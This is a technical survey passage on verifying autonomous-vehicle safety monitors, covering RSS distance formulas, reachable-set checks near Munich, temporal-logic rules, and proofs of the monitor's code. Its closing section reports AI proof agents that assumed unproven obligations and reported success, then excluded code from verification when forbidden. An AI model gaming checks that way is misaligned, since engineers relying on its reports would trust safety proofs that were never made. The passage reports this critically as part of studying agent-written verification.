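| Accepted property | No holes in the scene, and every object is beyond its relative stopping distance | The learned software has listed every obstacle that the simple detector finds in the car's way | None: the method corrects each estimate to the riskiest state that fits it |
| Main assumptions | Accurate velocity for each point, known braking limits | Stationary obstacles of a minimum height, clear air, limited speed | True state among the candidates, valid ranking of risk |
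| Measured results | Four simulated scenarios, no error rates | No misses among 7,565 obstacles in clear weather | 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios rescued |
| Still trusted | LiDAR, monitor, brakes | LiDAR, simple detector, brakes, and the learned software's response to obstacles it has listed | Camera, control software, the network that supplies the candidates |

### Can a monitor do its own perception?

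Jackson and colleagues argued that a monitor with its own perception could not be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. Depth Clustering answers part of this objection well for stationary obstacles in clear weather. It is simple enough to analyse, has a stated limit on what it can miss, and can process a scan in 40 ms on a single processor core. A monitor can evidently do some of its own perception and still be sensitive, at least at town speeds.

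The evidence on tolerance is much weaker. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full algorithm also groups points and filters out noise to reduce false alarms, but *Perception Simplex* proves nothing about these steps. A noise filter could delete a real obstacle, the same difficulty Jackson and colleagues raised with snow. Without a filter, a snowflake could look like an obstacle that the learned software has failed to list, and the car would brake. Bansal and colleagues left rain, fog, dust and smoke to future work and did not test snow. The simple detector also provides no lane lines, so the monitor needs those from the learned software to avoid stopping for obstacles in the next lane.

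The two designs could be combined. The monitor would run the simple detector on the full scan, so the controller could not hide an obstacle by leaving out its points. The controller would have to justify ignoring any detection in the car's way. For an obstacle in the next lane, it could submit lane lines that pass both tests. For snow, it could submit readings from beyond the flakes, spaced closely enough to rule out anything larger. The car would brake for any detection that the controller could not justify ignoring.

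## Writing the criteria for planned motion and traffic rules

Criteria for planned motion determine whether the car's next manoeuvre is acceptable, taking as given the surroundings established by the tests for detected objects. They need assumptions about how other people will behave, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car could avoid such situations only by never leaving the car park. They propose the weaker requirement that the car should never cause a collision and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

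Their model is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. It gives a mathematical form to the legal duty to take reasonable care, starting from five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
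- If you can avoid a collision without causing another, you must.

### The safe following distance

RSS turns the rule about hitting someone from behind into a minimum gap. The formula assumes a bad case: the car ahead brakes as hard as it reasonably might, while the car behind speeds up during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

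or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | speed of the car behind | 20 m/s |
| *u* | speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| *a* | its greatest acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | the least it will brake after that | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | the most the car ahead will brake | 8 m/s² |

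During the response time, the car behind travels 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 441/8 = 55.1 m to stop, while the car ahead stops in 400/16 = 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m, which the car covers in two seconds. The relative stopping distance that Guajardo and colleagues used omits response time, so it would be zero for two cars with the same speed and brakes.

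The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| The car ahead can brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The response time is 1 s | 56.5 m |
| The car ahead can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rain halves the braking of both cars | 70.5 m |

The car's guaranteed braking affects the gap more than any other value its designers control. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the gap, but the car must then achieve 6 m/s² whenever it relies on the shorter gap, including on worn tyres. Near the example's values, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 3.2 m to the gap, so ρ must include any time the monitor spends waiting for several rejections in a row.

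Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. A very large *B* makes the assumption safer but makes the car drive more timidly. With an infinite *B*, the car treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, as the LiDAR rules do.

The assumption about *B* can fail even if every car's brakes are ordinary. If the car ahead hits a stalled truck, it stops almost at once. A car following 40.4 m behind and responding exactly as the formula assumes would hit the car ahead at about 14 m/s, or 32 mph.

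### When the gap is too short

RSS also defines a proper response to an unsafe gap. The car behind may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again. If the car is stationary, it must not set off. A monitor could therefore accept a proposed action if the gap is safe or if the action is a proper response. With several vehicles nearby, the monitor can compute the limit on acceleration for each one and apply the strictest.

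Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this prevents rear-end collisions on a single-lane road where nobody reverses. The argument runs from one safe moment to the next:

1. The car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. If the gap later becomes too short, it was just long enough an instant earlier, so the proper response still has room to work.
3. The response continues until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. In either case there has been no collision, and the argument starts again.

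The second step fails when another driver cuts in, because the gap can shrink from 60 m to 10 m at once. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is responsible for the reduced gap.

The proof of the distance formula assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*, so that the gap is shortest either at the start or after both cars have stopped. The lemma that states the formula omits this condition, and the paper suggests a larger *b* for self-driving cars because they can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a truck at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s and no acceleration, the formula gives 21.25 m. But the two vehicles are closest after 3.5 s, when both are moving at 6 m/s, and they need an initial gap of 23.5 m to avoid a collision. A monitor that uses the formula should check that *b* is smaller than *B* or use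 a second formula for the other case. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, gives a second formula that produces the correct 23.5 m.

They also criticise RSS for lacking a formal specification, which makes it hard to verify a car's plans while it is driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar complaint and restates the rules in deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves that cars obeying the model do not collide. The proof covers only the longitudinal direction, so it leaves out lane changes.

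### Plans that avoid every lawful move

A following distance helps little at a junction or beside a pedestrian. Pek and Althoff check the whole planned path instead. For each moment in the next few seconds, they calculate the area that another road user could lawfully occupy, called the reachable set. A plan that stays out of all these areas cannot lead to a collision unless somebody breaks the rules or the description of the scene is wrong.

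Reachable sets grow quickly. Suppose another car is travelling at 10 m/s, can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² and has a top speed of 13.9 m/s. After one second it could be anywhere in a stretch of about 5 m, and after three seconds in a stretch of about 30 m. If the monitor required the autonomous car's intended path to avoid the other car's entire reachable set for many seconds ahead, it would reject most plans in traffic.

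Pek and Althoff therefore require only the first part of the intended path to be safe, and add an escape route:

1. The planner proposes a path, which may rely on other drivers doing what they usually do.
2. The verification software finds the last point on the path from which the car can still certainly avoid a collision.
3. From that point, it plans a fail-safe path that stays out of every reachable set and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
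4. If it finds one, it accepts the intended path up to that point, followed by the fail-safe path.
5. If not, the car keeps to the plan it accepted last, including the fail-safe path at the end.

The proof again proceeds cycle by cycle. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle, it either has a new accepted plan or continues with the old one, and both end safely. A rejection therefore triggers a manoeuvre that the software has already checked against the traffic, rather than the unchecked braking it triggers in the original certified control design.

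The escape can be a swerve into a free lane instead of a stop in the same lane. With the limits Pek and Althoff used in their tests, a car at 13.9 m/s needs about 28 m to brake for a stationary obstacle, but only about 17 m to swerve.

The method would fit the certificate scheme well, although Pek and Althoff did not design it for that purpose. Finding a fail-safe path requires an optimisation program, which would be hard to verify. Checking a path that the controller supplies is much easier, because the monitor only has to calculate the reachable sets, test for overlap and confirm that the path is drivable and ends safely. An error in the optimisation program could then make the monitor reject a planned motion needlessly, but not accept a dangerous one.

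The time needed for the check depends on how many road users are nearby. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with coarse, cautious reachable sets and refine them if there is time, so the car always has some answer. Stopping early can only make the check stricter than necessary.

### Test drives near Munich

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the normal planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, then took the fail-safe path and stopped directly in front of it. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car escaped onto the shoulder. In a third, a pedestrian, represented by a foam figure with simulated movement, entered the lane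 and the car swerved around it.

A separate trial measured how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic. A person drove a 17 km route four times in March 2019, and the researchers later checked the driver's control inputs as if a planner had proposed them. They report the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 6,056 (98.36%) passed. Pek and Althoff examined the other 101 by hand:

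| Reason for the rejection | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| The description of the scene was too uncertain | 18 | yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | yes |
| The software lacked a right-of-way rule | 33 | no |
| The optimisation program failed | 14 | no |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | no |

The 54 unjustified rejections occurred in about 23 minutes of driving, whereas a robotaxi fleet might aim for one needless stop in 10,000 hours. But they would have been much milder than emergency stops, with the longest lasting 1.75 seconds and slowing the car by 30%. Most of the causes also look fixable. Missing traffic rules led to 33 of the 54 rejections, and moving the optimisation program into the controller would at least keep its faults out of the monitor. These counts are calculated from the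 percentages in the paper.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee "legal safety". Like RSS, it excludes collisions for which only another road user would be to blame. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) had already noted this limit in both approaches. Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on others following common-sense rules, though their own proof relies on others following the law. Their prediction has the advantage that it can widen the reachable set of a particular road user who has misbehaved.

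### A certificate for reaching a goal and stopping

Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, apply the certificate idea to indoor robots and cite the MIT project as earlier work. Their planner, GeoDiff, has to get a robot through a doorway, turn it and stop it within a few centimetres of a target. Its certificate covers the complete manoeuvre and contains:

- an identifier that ties it to one task and one set of observations;
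- a division of the route into short pieces that leave no moment unchecked;
- for each piece, evidence that a gap separates the robot's whole body from every obstacle;
- limits on the commands and on how far the robot may stray from the route;
- evidence that each piece ends where the next one may begin;
- evidence that every position where the robot might stop is inside the target area.

If the checker accepts, the robot should move safely, be able to brake safely at any point on the route, and stop inside the target, for every starting position and disturbance within the stated limits. Checking only the final stop would miss a robot that has to brake halfway through a turn and ends up against the door frame.

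Zheng and colleagues prove this under six assumptions. The robot's real shape and movement must match the model, its tracking and braking errors must stay within the limits, and the map must include all occupied space while the certificate is valid. Errors that the certificate treats as shared must have a common source. The checker's calculations must err on the safe side, and each piece of the route must finish in a limited time. Engineers could verify the assumption about calculations by verifying the checker's code, but Zheng and colleagues have no machine-checked proof of it.

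Treating errors as shared can make a certificate much easier to obtain. Suppose an obstacle appears to be 1 m away, and one positioning error of up to 30 cm shifts the robot and the obstacle equally on the map. Other errors change the measured distance by at most 15 cm. If the checker treats the shift as shared, it cancels out, and the true distance is between 0.85 and 1.15 m. If the checker treats the two shifts as independent, the distance could be between 0.25 and 1.75 m. The same reasoning applies to a car that measures its own position and the lane's position with the same sensor.

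Zheng and colleagues made the 139 tasks in the main test from floor plans with doorways scaled to about 0.9 m. The robot was 0.9 m long and 0.62 m wide. GeoDiff certified 61 of the tasks within 15 seconds at a tolerance of 5 cm. A simpler version certified 44. Adjusting final manoeuvres that narrowly failed raised that to 50, and reusing repeated calculations alone raised it from 44 to 55. GeoDiff does both. At a tolerance of 15 cm, GeoDiff certified 102.

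The best of the three existing planners found routes for 119 of the 139 tasks, but only 13 of these routes led to a certificate in time. Converting the routes into GeoDiff's format caused some of the failures, so the other 106 routes were not necessarily unsafe.

A further trial shows why the assumption about tracking errors matters. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, a robot followed routes from accepted certificates, but its controller did not carry out the certified movements exactly, and the robot collided twice in 710 runs. The theorem did not apply to those runs because nobody had shown that the controller stayed within the certified limits. A car has the same weak point between its monitor and its low-level controller.

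The method is still far from ready for road use. In 15 seconds, a car at 70 mph travels about 470 m, and the map would have to allow for everything traffic could do in that time.

### Translating a traffic rule into a formula

Many traffic rules depend on the order and timing of events, such as whether a car stopped before it entered a junction. Temporal logic can express these rules by adding operators such as *always*, *eventually* and *once* (at some time in the past) to ordinary logic, each with an optional time window in seconds. Translating the duty to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead into temporal logic takes four steps.

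1. Replace "safe distance" with something measurable. Here *gap* is the measured distance and *d* is the RSS distance at the current speeds:

   *gap* ≥ *d*

2. Limit the rule to times when there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane:

   *ahead* implies *gap* ≥ *d*

3. Apply it to the whole drive:

   always (*ahead* implies *gap* ≥ *d*)

4. Add an exception for a driver whose gap has just disappeared because somebody cut in. The rule has to state how long the exception lasts, say five seconds:

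   always ((*ahead* and not once[0, 5] *cut-in*) implies *gap* ≥ *d*)

The last version is fair to the driver behind but leaves a hole, because for five seconds after a cut-in the car may do anything, even accelerate. The braking part of the RSS proper response closes most of it. With *historically*[0, 0.5] meaning "throughout the last half second", we can write

always ((*v* > 0 and historically[0, 0.5] (*ahead* and *gap* < *d*)) implies *braking* ≥ 4)

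A moving car whose gap has been too short for half a second must now brake by at least 4 m/s².

Both formulas refer only to the present and the past, so a monitor can evaluate them immediately. If the exception instead required the gap to *eventually* be safe again within five seconds, a monitor running on the road might need five more seconds of data to evaluate it. A rule of that kind is useful only for checking a planned path, which already specifies the next five seconds.

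Temporal logic can also measure the margin by which a car keeps or breaks a rule. If the safe distance is 40.4 m and the measured gaps are 45, 42 and 39 m, the margins are 4.6, 1.6 and −1.4 m. The margin for "always" is the smallest of these, −1.4 m, so the car has broken the rule by 1.4 m.

Some traffic logics cannot express this rule. Researchers introduced Multi-Lane Spatial Logic in 2011 to prove that motorway traffic is safe. It deliberately leaves out how vehicles accelerate and brake, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025). OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry standard for describing test scenarios, has included its own temporal logic since 2022.

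### Sixty formulas on a two-hour drive

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, tested whether a cheap computer can check many such formulas while a car is driving. They put a $55 Raspberry Pi 4 in the boot of an autonomous vehicle and gave it 60 formulas, including lane-keeping limits, following distances and collision probabilities. The car drove 87 km in two hours on city streets and highways. The computer checked all 60 formulas 85 times a second, and its slowest check took 11.09 ms, within the 11.76 ms deadline.

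SENTIL, Quansah and Bonnah's monitoring program, detected 23 violations during the drive, about one every five minutes. In three of them, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below the required level while the car was merging in dense traffic. The drive is good evidence that the monitoring is fast enough, but it provides almost no evidence about accuracy, because Quansah and Bonnah do not report how many of the 23 were false alarms or whether the program missed any violations. Many of the 60 specifications are engineering limits rather than traffic laws.

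The probabilistic formulas extend ordinary temporal logic. In a simulated drive, for example, one formula required at least a 99% probability of no collision in the next ten seconds. At a crowded junction, the estimated probability dropped to 94% because the pedestrians' paths were uncertain, although the car stayed within its fixed limit for lane position. The car slowed down and moved further away, and the estimate recovered within 1.8 seconds.

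A threshold of 99% may be a useful warning level, but it is much too weak as a safety requirement. An hour contains 360 ten-second periods, so a car that was always exactly at the threshold would average between three and four collisions an hour. Allowing only one collision in a million hours would require a risk of about 3 in a billion per period. Estimating such small risks takes much longer. With a specialised method, SENTIL took 8.3 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor to assess a collision risk of 1 in 10 million.

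### The dispute over "provably safe" cars

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum, debated how much such proofs establish. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (Manheim, 2024) argued that a car could be provably safe if engineers combined a formally verified operating-system kernel, like seL4, with driving software that obeys RSS and sensors with known failure rates. Neural networks could still do the driving, with simple verified code restricting what they may do. Certified control uses a similar arrangement, but the MIT project requires evidence for each action, while Manheim relies on failure rates for the sensors.

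The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich replied that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Engineers can use failure rates for brakes and engines because they know the hazards. A perception system also has to detect inputs unlike anything in its training data, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that. The behaviour of toddlers, deer and people on newly invented vehicles is similarly hard to bound. Safety also declines after a product's release, for instance when the company cuts the staff who maintain it.

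Another commenter, whom Manheim calls Oliver, objected to the use of RSS in particular. The essay originally stated that if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Oliver listed other causes: a road more slippery than the car had estimated, software that misreads the road layout from correct sensor readings, an obstruction that forces cars off the marked road, and pedestrians, whom Oliver thought the rules ignored.

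Manheim replied that the RSS paper does cover pedestrians. For example, it requires cars to yield to them on residential streets and to be able to stop at least 50 cm away from them. Oliver accepted that the paper mentions pedestrians but objected that it assumes they follow rules too, which real pedestrians often don't. Manheim then changed the essay to say that the cars would *cause* accidents only if their sensors were wrong.

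Oliver was right about the original wording, and the correction matters for anyone who writes acceptance criteria, because proving that a car won't be at fault in a collision doesn't prove that it won't collide. Manheim also said that the last RSS rule, to avoid any collision you can, is the hardest to check and is generally not needed for the guarantee about fault. If a monitor left that rule out, the car could hit a jaywalker it had time to avoid, and the proof would still hold. Fault can also be hard to assign. One commenter asked who is to blame when a car slides on ice that the city should have cleared.

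A third objection was that verified code would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or permit actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim expected simple speed limits to be enough in most situations. The Munich recordings give this view some support, since a strict check accepted more than 98% of a human driver's inputs in busy traffic. The robot trial is evidence against it in tight spaces, where most routes never received a certificate. Neither result addresses Dietterich's objection, because both checks rely on the description of the scene being correct.

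Dietterich suggested calling the goal "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety provided that a stated list of assumptions holds. Dietterich also suggested measuring progress by how far engineers can shrink that list. Manheim agreed and added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title.

A car that measures the grip of the road no longer has to assume a fixed braking rate, but the assumption that pedestrians stay on the pavement is harder to remove. Without it, the car must allow for someone 1 m from its path who, walking at 1.4 m/s, can reach that path in 0.7 seconds. To be certain of stopping by then, a car with a response time of 0.5 s and brakes of 4 m/s² could drive no faster than about 0.9 m/s, which is slower than the pedestrian walks.

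## Verifying the monitor and counting the code left to prove

An acceptance specification protects a car only if the monitor's program applies it correctly. Jackson and colleagues proved in 2021 that their LiDAR monitor applies its specification correctly. They did not verify the lane-line monitor or the one that combines camera and LiDAR data.

The proof was written by hand in the style of Hoare logic, a standard method for reasoning about programs. In this method, the person writing the proof places assertions between the lines of the program. Each assertion is a statement about the variables that must be true whenever the computer reaches that point. The writer then shows that if the assertion before a line is true, the assertion after it will be true once the line has run.

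Proving code with loops takes an extra step because the same lines can run many times. For each loop, the prover looks for an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass.

The LiDAR monitor stores its verdict in one variable, *result*, which starts as true. It checks the vertical spread, then goes through the rows in an outer loop and checks each row's horizontal spread. Two inner loops check the distance and height of every point and the gaps between neighbouring points. A final loop compares the stated heights of neighbouring rows.

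### One loop worked through

With the syntax corrected and shorter names, the last loop is:

```
i = 0
while i < n - 1:
    result = result and abs(h[i] - h[i+1]) <= step
    i = i + 1
```

Here *n* is the number of rows, and Python numbers them from 0. Suppose *step* is 0.45 m, the stated heights are 1.00, 0.60, 0.10 and −0.30 m, and the certificate has passed every earlier check.

| *i* | Heights compared | Difference | *result* after the pass |
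|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.60 m | 0.40 m | true |
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.10 m | 0.50 m | false |
| 2 | 0.10 and −0.30 m | 0.40 m | false |

The invariant is that *result* is true exactly if every earlier check succeeded and every pair compared so far is at most *step* apart. The proof goes as follows:

1. Before the first pass, the loop has compared no pairs, so the invariant only repeats the assertion that precedes the loop.
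2. Each pass compares one more pair and combines the outcome with the old value of *result*. If the invariant was true before the pass, it is true afterwards.
3. The loop stops when *i* reaches *n* − 1. By then it has compared every pair, so the invariant now includes the whole row-separation rule.

Suppose a programmer left out the old value of `result` and wrote `result = abs(h[i] - h[i+1]) <= step`. In the example, the last pair would turn `result` back to true, and the monitor would accept a certificate with a 50 cm gap. A test in which the only wide gap came last would miss this bug, but the proof would fail at step 2.

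These steps prove only what is true if the loop finishes. Jackson and colleagues show that it does finish by using the number of items left, which falls by one in each pass and cannot fall forever.

The invariant is an "exactly if" statement, so the proof shows that the monitor accepts only certificates that satisfy every rule and never rejects one that does. The limits *gap*, *step* and *dev* are variables in the proof, so engineers can change them without proving the program again.

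### Errors that the proof does not cover

The program in the proof is a variant of the one that ran on the racecar. The racecar's version sorted the points itself. The printed listing also isn't valid Python, because it uses `&&` instead of `and`, increments its counters with `++`, and has an extra closing bracket. These errors are easy to correct, but the corrected program is a third version, and someone has to confirm that the proof still applies to it.

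A run-time error can also stop the monitor before it accepts or rejects a certificate. The monitor divides by a point's forward distance to project it, and it projects the first and last points of each row before checking any distances in that row. If either point is directly beside the scanner, its forward distance is zero, and the monitor would crash instead of rejecting the certificate. Checking the distances first, and rejecting the certificate at once if one is too short, would prevent this.

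Python doesn't check types in advance, so a complete proof would also have to show that the certificate contains numbers wherever the program expects them. Jackson and colleagues left this out of their proof. For a real car they suggest a more suitable language, such as MISRA-C (a restricted form of C) or SPARK (a version of Ada designed for verification).

The proof also treats numbers as exact. Rounding errors are far too small to matter beside tolerances of several centimetres, but computers have a special value called "not a number", which results from operations such as multiplying infinity by zero. Any test of whether this value is larger or smaller than a limit is false. The monitor rejects it because each rule requires a comparison to be true. If a programmer instead wrote every rule as a condition for rejection, such as "reject if the point is closer than *d*", the monitor would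 accept the value.

### How the specification shortened the program

Jackson and colleagues published line counts for the LiDAR and vision monitors in 2020, and new counts for LiDAR followed in 2021. In each case they compared the monitor with the part of the controller that produces its certificates.

| | LiDAR, 2020 | LiDAR, 2021 | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 82 | 32 | 325 |
| Controller | 2,231 | 2,162 | 1,072 |
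| of which libraries | 2,064 | 2,064 | 460 |
| of which the project's own code | 167 | 98 | 612 |
| Controller lines per monitor line | 27 | 68 | 3.3 |

The LiDAR monitor became shorter mainly because the 2021 specification moved the sorting of points and the tracking of row heights to the controller. The monitor only has to compare each value with the next one or with a limit.

It doesn't have to check that the points are in order, because the lemma behind the density rule holds for points in any order. A sorting mistake can cause a needless rejection but never a wrong acceptance. For example, suppose *gap* is 10 cm and a row has points at 0, 10, 20 and 30 cm. If the controller lists them as 0, 20, 10 and 30, the distance between the first two is 20 cm and the certificate fails.

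The change also removed Python's built-in sorting function, which is fairly complex, from the trusted base. The counts don't include that function, so the true reduction is larger than the one in the table.

But the new specification is weaker, because a certificate that states heights but contains no points can pass. The missing checks would add only a few lines.

A change in how lines were counted may also explain some of the drop. The controller's own code shrank from 167 to 98 lines even though it had taken over the sorting. Jackson and colleagues first specified in 2021 that they counted lines without comments.

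### Fewer points to check

A full LiDAR scan has more than 25,000 points, far more than the monitor needs. Richmond's controller discards those outside the lane and then works along each row from left to right. From each point it keeps, it jumps to the furthest point within *gap* and drops everything in between. Looking further ahead could not reduce the number of points kept, though Richmond thought it sometimes might. Any later point within reach of a shorter jump is also within reach of the longest one.

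Richmond timed the programs on one recorded scan, with and without this trimming, on a 2017 laptop.

| | Untrimmed | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the certificate | over 25,000 | about 70 |
| Controller | 6.97 ms | 9.65 ms |
| Monitor | 3.26 ms | 0.59 ms |
| Both together | 10.23 ms | 10.23 ms |

Trimming moved about 2.7 ms of work from the trusted program to the untrusted one but saved no time overall. The monitor returned the same verdict with and without it. A scan arrives every 50 ms, so the monitor could easily check each one.

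The 2020 paper gives a much longer time for an average certificate, on the order of tens of milliseconds, and does not explain the difference. Neither figure includes signatures. Richmond's separate timings imply that verifying 70 points would take about 0.5 ms with the shared-secret hash and nearly 9 ms with Ed25519. The hash would then take about as long as all the geometric checks together, and Ed25519 would take 15 times as long as those checks.

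A trimmed certificate has little margin, because many of its points are almost *gap* apart. Suppose the monitor calculates *d* from a signed speed reading, as it should, and gets a value 1% higher than the controller's. The distances between points on the projection plane then all grow by 1%, and some will exceed *gap*. The controller should therefore trim to slightly less than *gap*.

### What the line counts compare

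The ratio of 68 to 1 comes mostly from two libraries. The controller uses 739 lines of library code to find each point's neighbours and 1,325 lines from NumPy, a numerical library. Without them, the controller has about three times as many lines as the monitor. Including the libraries is fair if the alternative is a monitor that filters snow the same way, since engineers would have to verify the libraries too. It is less fair if the alternative is a monitor that ignores nearby points and applies the density rule. That monitor would probably have given the same verdicts in the racecar tests.

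The counts may also treat the monitor and the controller differently. Richmond's certificate stored its points in a NumPy array, but the tables list NumPy only under the controller. With the untrimmed certificate, each extra point added only about a tenth of a microsecond to the monitor's running time. An ordinary Python loop would be much slower, so the monitor probably used NumPy too.

The line counts for vision include library code for both the controller and the monitor, and the controller is only 3.3 times as long as the monitor. This controller was the simple detector for coloured tape. openpilot's lane finder is a neural network with about 26 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers. Counting its lines of code provides little information about it because its behaviour depends on learned weights.

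Jackson and colleagues argue that verifying the vision monitor is more feasible than verifying such a network, because the monitor uses only classical image processing. They still call the verification "a tricky task". They would first need a more exact specification, including the tolerances that the papers leave open.

A production driving system would be much larger than any of these controllers, which would raise the ratio. The monitor would also grow, because its 32 lines check only one action, continuing ahead, and omit signatures, time stamps, speed readings and the response to a rejection.

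### What stays trusted

The proof covers only the monitor's source code, but the safety claim also depends on everything that runs the code or supplies its data.

| Trusted part | On the racecar | How engineers could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor program | Python, with a hand proof of a variant | a machine-checked proof of the program that runs |
| Language runtime | the Python 2 interpreter | a compiled language with a verified compiler |
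| Operating system | Linux with ROS, a framework for robot software | a verified kernel |
| Cryptography and clocks | LiDAR signatures tried only in simulation | verified code, and measurements of the clocks |
| Sensors | LiDAR scanner and camera | testing and inspection |
| Low-level controller and actuators | those of the model car | proofs for the software, tests for the hardware |

Jackson and colleagues count lines for only one of these parts, the monitor program. Even seL4, a kernel designed to be small, has about 270 times as many lines as the LiDAR monitor.

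Verified versions of some of these parts already exist. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. The compiler is about 6,000 lines long, and the proof about 32,000. A monitor written in C could be compiled with CompCert and run on seL4, and most of the software beneath it would then have a proof. The sensors and brakes would still need physical tests.

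### The cost of proof in 2021

Jackson and colleagues argued for a small trusted base largely on grounds of cost. They wrote that conventional software might cost $10 to $50 per line, while NASA's flight software had cost over $1,000 per line even without formal verification. Proving seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, had taken 25 to 30 person-years.

At seL4's rate, the 32-line monitor would take about a month to prove, and the 2,162 lines that produce its certificates would take five or six years. The comparison is rough because kernels and driving software differ, but it explains why moving a sorting step out of the monitor seemed worthwhile.

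According to Donaldson, adding one feature to seL4 also required about a person-year of re-verification. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, shortening the specification would save even more work than shortening the program.

### Proofs written by AI agents

By 2026, AI agents could write most proofs of this kind. Donaldson, who had struggled for years to make formal verification work on large programs, describes the best models of late 2025 as a step change. Nobody has to trust their proofs, because a small conventional program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid step. Certified control likewise relies on a small trusted program to check the output of a larger, untrusted one.

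The closest counterpart to seL4 is the proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). The theorem is about the compiled program, so the trusted base does not include the compiler. Agents wrote the proofs, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall method, helped design the specifications of the internal parts, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper.

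In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used SPARK, one of the languages Jackson and colleagues suggested. Agents wrote and verified nearly all of a collection of security software, including encryption and network protocols. For most modules, they proved only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-range list positions. Division by zero is also a run-time error, so Philipp's tool would report the possible one in the monitor, which the hand proof leaves out.

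Other projects suggest that these results are not isolated. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how agents proved cryptographic code written in Rust. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs from Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs, and had an agent write them again. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes a memory manager for the language OCaml with more than 100,000 lines of agent-written code and proof.

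| Work | Code | Proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | about 200,000 lines | 25–30 person-years |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | about 1.6 million lines | 102 days |
| Philipp | 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK | 49,280 proof obligations | 16 hours of supervision and €150 for three modules |
| *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software* | cryptography in Rust | about 125,000 lines | a few dollars per line of code |
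| Kan and colleagues | none, only existing lemmas | 4,257 lemmas | about 380 hours of model time |

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, roughly ten times as many as seL4's. This length matters little if nobody has to write or read the proof. Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on it full time for all 102 days, it took little more than half a person-year, around a fiftieth of the effort for seL4.

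These costs are not directly comparable. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than verifying the code by hand, but the estimate comes from one module, which a junior developer had also verified. Kan and colleagues gave the agent every lemma's statement, so their result covers only writing the proofs. Still, at three dollars a line, proving the 32-line LiDAR monitor would cost about $100 and proving the code that produces its certificates about $6,500, so cost alone is no longer a strong reason to keep the monitor that short.

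### Mistakes in the specification

A proof checker does not verify that a specification is correct. Philipp's collection contained defects even though every proof obligation had passed. In one protocol, the agent swapped two inputs to a secret-key calculation. No specification covered their order, so the proofs succeeded. The mistake emerged only when the program exchanged encrypted data with an independent implementation.

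The agents also exploited weak checks. When one agent could not prove some obligations, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification. Kan and colleagues blocked such shortcuts automatically by rejecting any proof that added an assumption or dropped a lemma. Engineers who use an agent to verify a monitor need similar checks, because the agent could otherwise assume the safety property it was supposed to prove.

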